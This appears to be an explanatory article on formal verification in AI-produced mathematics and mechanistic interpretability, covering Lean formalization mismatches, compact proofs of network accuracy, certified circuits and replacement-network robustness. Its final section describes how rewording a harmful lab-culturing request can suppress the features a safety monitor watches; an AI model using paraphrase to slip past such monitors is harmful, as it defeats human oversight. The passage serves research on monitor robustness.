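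In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the code with the paper and found that they give different arguments (*Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, 2026). The researchers begin with an example from school algebra. Suppose somebody wants to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factorization equals −1. They gave this argument to ChatGPT and asked for a Lean version. The model wrote a valid proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, but this does not confirm the original argument.

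Something similar happened in the Navier–Stokes project. One lemma concerns a smooth, periodic function F of two variables and an operation N that takes its derivative in a fixed direction. Given F, the lemma limits the size of the function N⁻¹F, whose derivative in that direction is F. The paper and the closest theorem in the code give these bounds:

$$\text{Paper:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

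Here the C^r norm is the largest value that a function or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches, and C_m and K_m are constants. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper's bound uses m + 4 derivatives of F and the code's bound uses m + 5. The code's bound is therefore weaker and does not establish the paper's.

The difference comes from the proofs. Both split F into waves and add up a bound for each wave. The bounds shrink with the cube of the frequency in the paper and with its fourth power in the code. Both sums are finite, but the faster decay requires an extra derivative. The paper and the code also bound the effect of pressure by different quantities, and Bastounis and colleagues could not obtain the paper's bound from the code's.

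According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the researchers accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and Hansen thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked only one of them. A mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma in other work would still have to check its proof or formalize it separately.

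Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is extremely hard in general. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem (predicting whether any given program will eventually stop), which no computer can solve in every case. The result is about resolving ambiguities in every possible text, so it doesn't rule out checking a particular one. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes. They had told it where to look, but its success still suggests that AI companies could do much more of this checking before publication.

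The paper matters because most mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that they believed the Navier–Stokes result but two weeks later had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano at Brown University said the paper was not written for humans and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

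### How much people still have to judge

For the Riemann Hypothesis, people had to decide whether one short definition matches what Riemann meant, whether the definitions it depends on are right, whether the three axioms are acceptable, and which checkers to trust. Most of this work was finished before Alpöge began, and it will also apply to any other proof of the hypothesis.

Reading the proof at ten seconds a line would take one person about 24 years of full-time work, and they would certainly miss things. In Sutherland's export, the statements of the five main theorems, along with the parts of mathlib they depend on, come to 51,692 declarations, compared with 1,468,418 for the full proof. Most of those 51,692 need no fresh attention, because they are basic facts and definitions that many other projects use.

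The millions of lines in between don't need to express what their author intended. If Claude gave a lemma a misleading name, or proved something different from what it intended, the final theorem would still be correct as long as the kernel accepted every step. Anthropic reports that in the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and agents wrote all the other statements. Pegden's Trellis relies on the same principle.

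More judgement is needed when people want to use the intermediate results. Every definition and theorem in a translated textbook should match the book, and language models can do only part of this checking. In *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations*, Gießing, Satpute and colleagues (2026) had a model compare statements from the Stacks Project with statements in mathlib. They reviewed 108 pairs that the model had called exact matches, and 103 were correct. In three of the five errors, the Stacks Project statement was about a more general kind of object than the mathlib statement. The model was worse at recognizing pairs that were equivalent but not identical, or in which one statement generalized the other, and the researchers recommend human oversight for those.

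An error rate of 5 in 108 would mean about 16 wrong matches among the 340 definitions and theorems of the combinatorics textbook that Gloeckle and colleagues translated. The true number may be much lower, because their agents are stronger than the model in this test and review each other's work, but Lean's check would not reveal any wrong matches that remained.

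## Can an explanation of a network be turned into a proof about its performance?

You can prove that a network answers at least 95 percent of inputs correctly, without understanding how it works, by running it on every possible input and counting the correct answers. But even short inputs can take an enormous number of values. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of how networks work to construct compact proofs, which guarantee a minimum level of performance with less computation than trying every input.

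Researchers can also use the method to judge explanations. A good explanation should allow a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the network's true accuracy. If the explanation misses something important, the proof will be long or its guarantee will be weak.

### What the verifier guarantees

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, define a verifier as a program that takes a network's weights θ and an explanation E, such as a label for each neuron, and returns a number V(θ, E). The number must never exceed the network's accuracy:

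$$V(\theta, E) \le \text{accuracy}(\theta) \quad \text{for all weights } \theta \text{ and every explanation } E$$

The lower bound has to be correct even when the explanation is false. If somebody mislabels half the neurons, the bound will probably drop, but it will still be correct. This is why Gross thinks automated interpretability could not cheat on such a test.

Two verifiers can bound a network's accuracy without an explanation of the network. One always returns 0, and researchers call this bound vacuous because it is correct but useless. The other runs the network on every input and returns its exact accuracy, which takes the most time. A good explanation should let a verifier prove a bound near the true accuracy in much less time than running every input takes.

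The proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument, written by people, that the verifier never overstates the accuracy of any network of the relevant kind. The second is the record of a computer running the verifier on one particular network. This record is far longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the amount of computation in the run.

Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the verifier uses the worst case, in effect patching the unexplained parts with whatever values would harm performance most.

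The theorem is only about the network's accuracy, not the mechanism behind it. Trying every input would prove the same theorem, so the evidence for an explanation is how much computation it saves compared with trying them all.

### A network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

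All the networks learned roughly the same method. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Adding 1 to a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the input is 40, 5, 12, 38, then 40 gets about 92 percent of the attention, which is about 12 times as much as 38 gets, while 5 and 12 get almost none. The head therefore raises the score of 40 far more than any other score.

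Some other facts about the networks turn out to matter for the proofs:

- The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.
- The last number, from which the head looks back at the others, has little influence on where the attention goes.
- The last number also affects the output directly, without going through the head, but this direct path is weak.

### From 16,777,216 cases to the scale of 262,144

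There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Gross and colleagues limited each input to four numbers because trying every possible input would have been impractical with longer ones.

The first saving comes from the way attention combines numbers. Take the input 40, 5, 12, 38 again, and pick any wrong answer. Let a(t) be the attention score of a number t, let d(t) be how much copying t favours the wrong answer over 40, and let c be the direct path's contribution. If we ignore the small effect of position, the wrong answer's lead over 40 is

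$$\frac{\sum_i e^{a(t_i)}\,d(t_i)}{\sum_i e^{a(t_i)}} + c \;=\; \frac{\sum_i F(t_i)}{\sum_i e^{a(t_i)}}, \qquad F(t) = e^{a(t)}\,\bigl(d(t)+c\bigr)$$

The denominator is positive, so the network prefers 40 whenever F(40) + F(5) + F(12) + F(38) is negative. That sum is the average of two others:

$$F(40) + 2F(5) + F(38) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(40) + 2F(12) + F(38)$$

If both are negative, so is their average. So if the network is right about both 40, 5, 5, 38 and 40, 12, 12, 38, the verifier doesn't need to check 40, 5, 12, 38.

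The same argument works for every input. The verifier only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are on the order of 64³ = 262,144 such combinations. The exact count differs because the other numbers can't exceed the largest and the third can appear more than once. For each combination, the verifier assumes the worst order, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because order hardly matters.

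The verifier also multiplies out the network's matrices once and reuses the results, so the total number of arithmetic operations falls by a factor of about four million, rather than 64. On average, this "cubic" proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 percent.

Most of this saving comes from the architecture. It would be possible for any network with one attention layer and no MLP, although the bound would be poor if the network had learned to rely on position.

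### Cheaper proofs with weaker guarantees

To reduce the computation to something on the scale of 64² = 4,096, the verifier must avoid checking every combination of three numbers. It can do this only by using what the network has learned.

Small numbers get little attention, so the verifier can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume that the head copies whichever would do the most harm. Because the direct path is weak, the verifier can also find its most harmful effect once, instead of checking every combination of last and largest number.

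Taking the worst case of each part of a network separately can greatly weaken the accuracy bound. Suppose one part adds 10 to a score when the last number is odd, and another part then subtracts 10. The two always cancel, but a verifier that minimizes each part separately uses an even number for the first and an odd number for the second, and gets −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect from one part to the other before minimizing. In the basic sub-cubic proof, this raised the average bound from 34.9 to 70.2 percent.

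The 64-by-64 table of attention scores can also be simplified. It has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. The rows are nearly the same, so a single pattern describes most of the table. Singular value decomposition is a standard way to split a table into patterns ordered by strength, and here the strongest pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. The verifier can use that pattern exactly and put a limit on everything else.

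| Proof | Main fact it uses | Operations (approximate) | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | None | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Attention averages its inputs, and order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Small numbers get little attention, and the direct path is weak | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplified attention | One pattern describes most attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
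| Simplified direct path | One pattern describes most of the direct path | 2 million | 63.3% |
| Both simplifications | Both of these patterns | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Attention matrices bounded separately | Each matrix behind the attention scores has a few strong patterns | 2 million | 31.6% |
| The same, with a simplified direct path | These patterns and the one in the direct path | 2 million | 28.3% |

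The proofs below the sub-cubic one save no operations on a network this small. The number of operations they need grows more slowly in some respects, so they could become worthwhile for larger networks. All of them still multiply out the matrices that do the copying, because the researchers found no way to bound that part with less computation.

The case for the method is stronger with longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers and reused the same proofs. Trying every input of 20 numbers would take about a billion trillion times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4 percent, compared with 91.4 percent for 10 numbers and 94.1 percent for 5.

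### Do better explanations give better proofs?

Gross and colleagues compared 102 types of proof: the exhaustive check, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. They found that shorter proofs need and provide more understanding.

The researchers measured understanding by counting how many numbers a proof leaves unexplained. The exhaustive check treats the network as an unknown table with 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, so it leaves about a billion numbers unexplained. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, mostly the entries of three 64-by-64 tables, and the proofs that simplify attention leave about 4,000. Shorter proofs generally left fewer numbers unexplained.

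Researchers can also learn about a network from the proofs. When Gross and colleagues replaced the direct path's effect for each last number with its average, the bound hardly changed, so the direct path must depend little on the last number. But they acknowledge that none of their proofs led to a qualitatively new insight.

They also found that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. A single pattern describes the attention scores more accurately in some of the 151 networks than in others. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was usually tighter when that pattern was more dominant. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance explained 41 percent of the variation in the bounds.

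If you pool all the types of proof, however, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. This is because a shorter description of a network, even a good one, usually discards more detail. It is therefore fairer to compare explanations by the bounds they give in proofs of similar length.

### Small errors without a pattern

The main obstacle is the part of a network that looks like noise. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. In one network, Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix and found that the product of the remainders could change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, adding 1 to a number raises its score by about 7, so the noise hardly matters.

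But a verifier that multiplies out the matrices does the work the proof was supposed to avoid. If it instead puts a limit on each of the four matrices separately and combines the limits, it can guarantee only that the noise is below 43. A faster method gives a limit of 97, and a standard measure that takes very little computation gives 2,732. With a limit of 97, the noise could outweigh a difference of about 14 between two numbers, so the verifier can't rule out that the network pays more attention to the number 30 than to the number 43. This is largely why the last two bounds in the table are so low.

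In the worst case, all the errors have the same sign. If you add 100 errors of 0.1 with random signs, the total is typically around 1, but the worst case is 10. The errors in these networks mostly cancel, but a proof would have to show why. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for the cancellation, and suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates that are usually right instead of guarantees.

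### Modular addition

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a network with an MLP. The network adds two numbers on a clock with 59 hours, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but had checked how the MLP gets from one to the other by trying every input.

Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral, the area under a curve. For a frequency k and a possible answer c, the integral is

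$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The right-hand side is greatest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron evaluates the curve at one value of φ, and its weights determine the width of a rectangle there. The sum of the neurons' outputs is the total area of the rectangles. The network studied in most detail does this for four frequencies.

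This gives a way to bound the MLP's error without running it on any input. The main part of the curve has a slope of at most 2, so a rectangle of width w, centred on its neuron's value of φ, contributes an error of at most w²/2. The verifier adds up these bounds and a small allowance for neurons that don't quite fit the formula, which gives a single bound that holds for every a, b and c.

For the four frequencies, the verifier guarantees that the error is at most 48 to 70 percent of the integral's typical size. The actual error is 3 to 5 percent. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and the resulting errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently. Their guarantee covers only the MLP's approximation and doesn't give a minimum accuracy for the whole network.

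In 100 of the 151 networks trained, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and output, as the explanation requires. Where the approximation was close in these networks, the median bound was 40 percent, compared with 85 percent for a naive bound.

### Choosing between two explanations

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to examine the two contradictory explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe. The networks learn to find the single shuffle of five cards that has the same effect as doing two shuffles in a row. Five cards have 120 possible shuffles, so the networks must do this for 14,400 pairs.

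Chughtai and colleagues argued that the network represents shuffles as matrices and multiplies them. Stander and colleagues argued that each neuron tests whether the combined shuffle belongs to a certain set, such as those that move card 2 to position 4. Wu and colleagues found that both teams had noticed real properties of the neurons but had missed how the neurons work together. In their own explanation, each neuron corresponds to a pair of points from a small set, and every shuffle rearranges the points in that set.

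If this is exactly right, the network has a useful symmetry. Given two shuffles x and y, its score for a possible answer z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ undoes x and y⁻¹ undoes y. For the correct answer, z = xy, this is always the shuffle that changes nothing. Running the network on one pair is therefore enough to determine how it scores the correct answer against the wrong ones for all 14,400 pairs.

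Real networks only approximate this symmetry, so the verifier works in four steps:

1. It uses the explanation's labels to build an ideal network that has the symmetry exactly.
2. It runs the ideal network once to find the margin by which the correct answer wins.
3. For each pair of shuffles, it calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which this limit is smaller than the margin.

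If the labels are wrong, the ideal network will be far from the real one, and few pairs will pass the last step.

Across 100 networks, the average bound was 50.4 percent, but about half the networks had bounds near 100 percent and most of the others had bounds of 0. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit the explanation, for example because some pairs of points had no neuron. For the other 55, the average bound was 91.7 percent. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair, and its advantage would grow for larger collections of shuffles.

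The verifier Wu and colleagues built from Stander and colleagues' explanation returned a bound of 0 for every network. A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one could result from how the explanation was turned into a verifier. Wu and colleagues admit that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been unnecessarily harsh.

Experiments that intervene on a network can have the opposite weakness. Stander and colleagues used such experiments to support their explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results still supported it.

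Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and causal circuit analysis. They consider compact proofs promising because they take account of many qualities of a good explanation, whereas current methods often neglect simplicity. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation paper, so the assessment is not independent.

### From replacement networks to proofs

In all this work, people had to design a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general procedure that starts from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the values at many layers from a single list of features.

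The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. Let ε_l be a limit on the difference between the network's values at layer l and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. Then we can use

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l$$

Here K_l is the most that layer l can magnify a difference in its input. The new error τ_l arises because applying the layer to its reconstructed input does not give exactly its reconstructed output. If every K_l is 2, an error of 0.1 can grow to 0.8 after three more layers, even without the new errors.

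Part of τ_l comes from interactions between features. If only one feature affected each neuron, the verifier could treat the features separately. In practice, several features affect each neuron, and because the MLP isn't linear, their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The procedure keeps the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error.

The researchers tried this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model that writes simple children's stories. At a typical neuron, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 percent of the total contribution from all features. Training crosscoders with a penalty on interactions raised this share to 60 percent with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

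They also tested keeping only the strongest feature for each neuron in the model's second layer. With an ordinary crosscoder, this preserved 10 percent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 63 percent for a crosscoder with a moderate penalty.

The bounds are still vacuous for the whole model, though not for a single MLP layer. The researchers had not expected a useful bound for the whole model, because a crosscoder lists features without describing the circuits that connect them. The reconstruction also gets worse in later layers. Even with all the features, it recovers more than 90 percent of the first MLP layer's contribution to performance but only 13 percent of the last layer's.

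### How large a network, and who writes the proofs?

The largest model for which these four papers describe a proof is the story-writing model, which has about 33 million parameters, but its useful bounds don't extend beyond one layer. The whole networks with useful accuracy bounds are tiny. For example, the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers has 8,320 parameters.

For that task, the cubic proof gives the best bound of any proof that takes less work than trying every input, averaging 95.3 percent. Wu and colleagues guaranteed at least 95 percent for 45 of their 100 networks, but their proof was only about three times as fast as trying every input.

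People found the mechanisms in the toy networks, designed the verifiers and showed that they are correct. Computers then did the calculations for each network. A crosscoder could replace some of the human work, because one general procedure would apply to any model with a crosscoder. So far this works only in principle.

These proofs are also less complete than a theorem in mathlib. Gross and colleagues wrote their general arguments in ordinary mathematics and only sketched some of them. The arguments assume exact real numbers, but the computer rounded numbers when it ran the networks and verifiers. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods could bound the effect of rounding, but left this for future work.

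## Can software certify that a circuit matches the model?

The compact proofs in the previous section guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network. Most claims in interpretability are instead that a circuit or a replacement network computes the same thing as the model it came from. Researchers usually test such a claim on a sample of inputs and report how closely the outputs agree. In 2026, three projects used neural-network verification to prove agreement over whole regions of inputs or internal values.

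### How a verifier covers infinitely many inputs

Neural-network verification uses software to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a region. The user specifies the region, such as all images that differ from a given photo by at most 0.01 in each pixel, and the outputs that count as failures. The verifier proves that no input in the region leads to a failure, finds one that does, or stops without an answer.

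The simplest method replaces each number in the network with an interval. Take a network with two neurons and one output:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2, but this bound is too loose to prove the claim. The true maximum is 1 because the two neurons are never positive together, but the intervals don't capture that both neurons depend on the same x. The verifier can fix this by splitting the region in two. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is 0, so y is at most 1. The same argument works for the other half, which completes the proof.

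Modern verifiers track how each neuron depends on the input, which gives tighter bounds and reduces the need for splitting. But the number of splits can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, can handle image networks with around a million parameters, but transformers are still difficult.

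### Running the circuit next to the model

A verifier takes one network, but a claim that a circuit matches the model involves two. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, solve this by joining the model and a copy of it into a single network. In the copy, every component outside the circuit has a fixed value, usually zero. Both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs.

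They call a circuit input-robust if its output f_C stays within a tolerance δ of the model's output f_G throughout the region:

$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of a chosen input}$$

This guarantee still depends on the fixed values. Zero may be a value that some component never takes in normal use, and a circuit that matches the model with zeros might not match it with other values. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, patching robustness. The circuit runs on a chosen input x, while the components outside it take the values h(z) that they would have if the model ran on some other input z:

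$$|f_C(x \mid \text{rest} = h(z)) - f_G(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region}$$

To check this, they give the two halves of the joined network separate inputs. The model runs on z and passes the values of its non-circuit components to the copy, which runs on x. An ordinary patching experiment tests one set of replacement values at a time, but this guarantee covers every set that an input in the region can produce.

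### Four meanings of "minimal"

The whole network always agrees with itself, so a certified circuit is informative only if it is small. Hadad and colleagues use a six-node example to show that "as small as possible" can mean four different things. The network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and combines its nodes by XOR (⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The nodes are:

- v₁ = x₂
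- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

A bit XORed with itself is 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the full network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs when removed nodes count as 0.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example | Why it qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | All six nodes | Without v₁ the output is always 0, though removing v₆ changes nothing |
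| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Each removal changes the output, though removing v₂ and v₃ together does not |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ | Together they give x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂, and neither does so alone |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ | It outputs x₂ by itself |

The circuit made up of the first five nodes is locally minimal as well as quasi-minimal, because removing any one of them changes the output. Hadad and colleagues use it as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but the full network is a better example. The last two rows also show that two circuits with no nodes in common can both match the model exactly.

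Their main search method starts with the whole network and tries removing each component once, keeping a removal if the remaining circuit is still faithful. On the XOR network, it removes only v₆, because every other single removal then makes the circuit unfaithful. It stops at five nodes, although one node would be enough.

The search gets stuck because adding a node can break a circuit that works. For example, v₁ alone is faithful, but adding v₂ makes the circuit unfaithful. If adding components never broke a faithful circuit, the same search would always end with a subset-minimal one. Hadad and colleagues prove that this property holds when they require both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of internal values from different inputs also occurs for some single input. The last condition is demanding. Two neurons that always have equal values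 violate it, because no input gives one neuron its value from one image and the other its value from a different image.

Under the same assumptions, they can also prove that a circuit is close to the smallest possible. Suppose removing components a and b from the full network makes it unfaithful. Then every faithful circuit must contain a or b. The verifier collects many such groups, and another program finds the smallest set of components that includes at least one from each group. No faithful circuit can be smaller than that set. In tests on 50 images of digits, some of the circuits found by the ordinary search were this size, so they were as small as possible.

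### Results on image networks

Hadad and colleagues tested four small networks. Three classify digits, traffic signs and everyday objects, respectively, and the fourth predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from images of the runway. In the digit network, the components are single neurons, in layers of 13, 11 and 10. In the other networks, they are filters, groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern across the image.

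Each circuit was for a batch of three images. An ordinary search tested agreement only on those images, while the certified search required a proof for the region around them. The researchers then used the verifier to find out how many of the ordinary circuits matched the model throughout the region:

| Task | Average size, ordinary | Average size, certified | Ordinary circuits that held throughout the region | Average time, certified |
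|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Taxiing | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits held, as certification guarantees, and on average they needed at most about three extra components. The ordinary search took less than half a second per circuit, so certification increases search time far more than circuit size. These figures exclude the 1 to 5 percent of cases in which the verifier's result was inconclusive.

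The ordinary circuits' failure rate depends on how agreement is defined. In the main test on digits, the circuit's score for the correct digit had to stay within 2 of the model's. The result of this test doesn't determine whether the circuit chooses the right digit. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the circuit to preserve at least half of the model's lead for its top choice over the runner-up, 73 percent of the ordinary circuits passed.

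The regions are also small, and certified circuits grow quickly as the regions get larger. For the taxiing network, each pixel could change by at most 0.005. At a limit of 0.01, the average certified circuit contained 7.9 of the network's 8 filters. For digits, increasing the limit from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average size from 15.8 neurons to 28.8.

Results for patching were similar. Of the circuits found by setting other components to zero, 38 to 58 percent still matched the model across the full range of patched values. Of those found by using average values instead, 33 to 63 percent did. Certified circuits were about the same size as circuits from the other two methods, but they weren't always small. On everyday objects, all three methods kept about 65 of the 72 filters.

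### Checking a circuit against a program

A circuit can match the model perfectly without anybody knowing what either computes. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) adds a short symbolic program as a description and checks that the circuit makes the same choices as the program. In the main task, the model reads text with an opening quotation mark and must choose a single or double mark to close it. In the other task, it must choose a square or curly closing bracket.

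Every claim is limited to a declared domain, here a fixed list of prompts, and to the two candidate tokens. Somani checks four properties:

- The circuit and the program make the same choice for every prompt in the domain.
- Changes to a prompt that shouldn't matter, such as different text inside the quotation marks, don't affect the choice.
- Removing any connection in the circuit changes the choice for at least one prompt.
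- The choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final vector changes by up to ε.

One could check the first three by running the circuit on every prompt. The last one covers infinitely many vectors, but it is easy to prove if the final step of the model is linear. Suppose the correct token leads the other by m, and the two tokens give weights u and v to the numbers in the final vector. Changing every number by at most ε can reduce the lead by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. The choice is therefore safe for any ε below

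$$\rho = \frac{m}{\sum_i |u_i - v_i|}$$

If the lead is 3 and the differences add up to 150, for example, the choice is safe for changes smaller than 0.02.

Somani first verified all four properties in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, using 128 inputs for each task. The quote circuit had three connections and the bracket circuit had six. These results apply to the trained network itself, although he built it from components that are easy to verify. When he trained the same design again, one of those components, a normalization step, made the proof of the last property inconclusive on half the inputs, but the check found no wrong choices. A version without normalization did not have this problem.

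### Building a circuit that can be verified

Somani then moved to a model the size of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. To make verification easier, he trained it with simpler attention and activation functions and later removed its normalization steps. These changes raised its prediction loss slightly, from 3.13 for an ordinary version to 3.21.

Finding circuits in this model did not work well enough. The circuit for the quote task, which had 17 connections, gave the wrong answer on one of 512 new prompts. The circuit for the bracket task got all 512 right, but only by keeping all 144 heads. Both tasks need the same basic algorithm, so Somani concludes that the difference comes from how the model distributes the computation.

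He therefore changed the model. Two attention heads in the quote circuit had learned where to look in the text, and he replaced this part of each head with a short program. He first retrained the whole model around the programs, but it still made the right choices without them. He succeeded when he froze everything except the matrices through which the two heads read and write information. Training then could not create a way around the programs, because switching off the two heads removed everything training had changed.

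One of the heads turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit runs from the token embeddings through the first MLP and one program head to the output. A solver verified all four properties over 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Removing any of the three connections gives the wrong answer on all 640 prompts with one type of quotation mark. The choice is safe for changes of up to 0.015 on every prompt, more than the 0.01 Somani had required.

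This proof is about the modified model. It does not show that the original attention head followed the program, or that the original model had a three-connection circuit. When Somani switched off both heads before installing any programs, the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right, so it evidently had another route to the answer, which the modified model still has. The circuit is enough to do the task, but for nearly all prompts the model doesn't need it. Somani also reports a prompt outside the declared domain on which the circuit fails.

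For circuits that are too hard to encode, he tested a third approach. He trained a small network, the surrogate, to imitate the circuit, and then used the solver to check whether a program matched the surrogate. The program for a bracket-counting circuit matched. The program proposed for a quote circuit had agreed with all the examples in the dataset, but the solver found an input on which it differed from the surrogate: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program gave a double closing mark, while the surrogate and the original circuit both gave a single one.

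| What the solver checked | Task | Result | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits in an 8,000-parameter transformer | Quotes and brackets | All four properties hold | The trained network itself |
| A circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 | Quotes | All four properties hold for 1,280 prompts | The model after the program replaced part of an attention head |
| A small network that imitates a circuit | Brackets | The program matches | The surrogate |
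| A small network that imitates a circuit | Quotes | The program does not match | The surrogate, though the original circuit makes the same choice on the counterexample |

If a surrogate agrees with the original circuit on every input in the domain, a proof about the surrogate's choices on those inputs also holds for the original. But the proof doesn't show that the two reach those choices in the same way.

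### Replacement networks under paraphrase

Interpretability researchers often read features from a sparse autoencoder or transcoder instead of the model itself. Ladner and Althoff ask whether these replacement networks still match the model when the wording of a sentence changes. Their motivating example is "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." They considered attacks that reword the request, such as changing "someone" to "somebody", and looked at the features of Gemma 2 2B at the word "culture". In the original sentence, four of the eight strongest features had biological labels, such as "mold growth and health implications". After the attack, none of those four remained in the top eight. A safety system that monitored such features could miss the request.

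However, Ladner and Althoff constructed the internal vector for this attack instead of taking it from an actual sentence. They recorded the vectors that the rewordings produced, drew a region around them, and searched it for the point that would suppress the biological features most. The region can include points that no sentence produces. For instance, if two numbers in the vector always rise together, a box around the recorded vectors still includes points where one is high and the other is low.

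They used the same kind of search to measure feature overlap in five models. Minor paraphrases replace one word with a synonym, medium ones replace all the content words before the target word, and for major ones a language model rephrases the sentence. The Jaccard index, used in the table below, is the number of features that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of 20 with 10 features in common therefore score 10/30, or about 0.33. Each cell shows the average over all layers, with the worst layer in brackets:

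| Model and replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 (0.27) | 0.18 (0.06) | 0.13 (0.05) |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 (0.70) | 0.62 (0.45) | 0.54 (0.38) |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.78 (0.62) | 0.59 (0.35) | 0.54 (0.33) |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 (0.46) | 0.33 (0.20) | 0.31 (0.20) |
| Gemma 3 1B, sparse autoencoder | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.49 (0.30) | 0.44 (0.30) |
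| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 (0.47) | 0.42 (0.18) | 0.38 (0.20) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sparse autoencoder | 0.66 (0.54) | 0.45 (0.26) | 0.42 (0.33) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 (0.56) | 0.40 (0.25) | 0.35 (0.21) |
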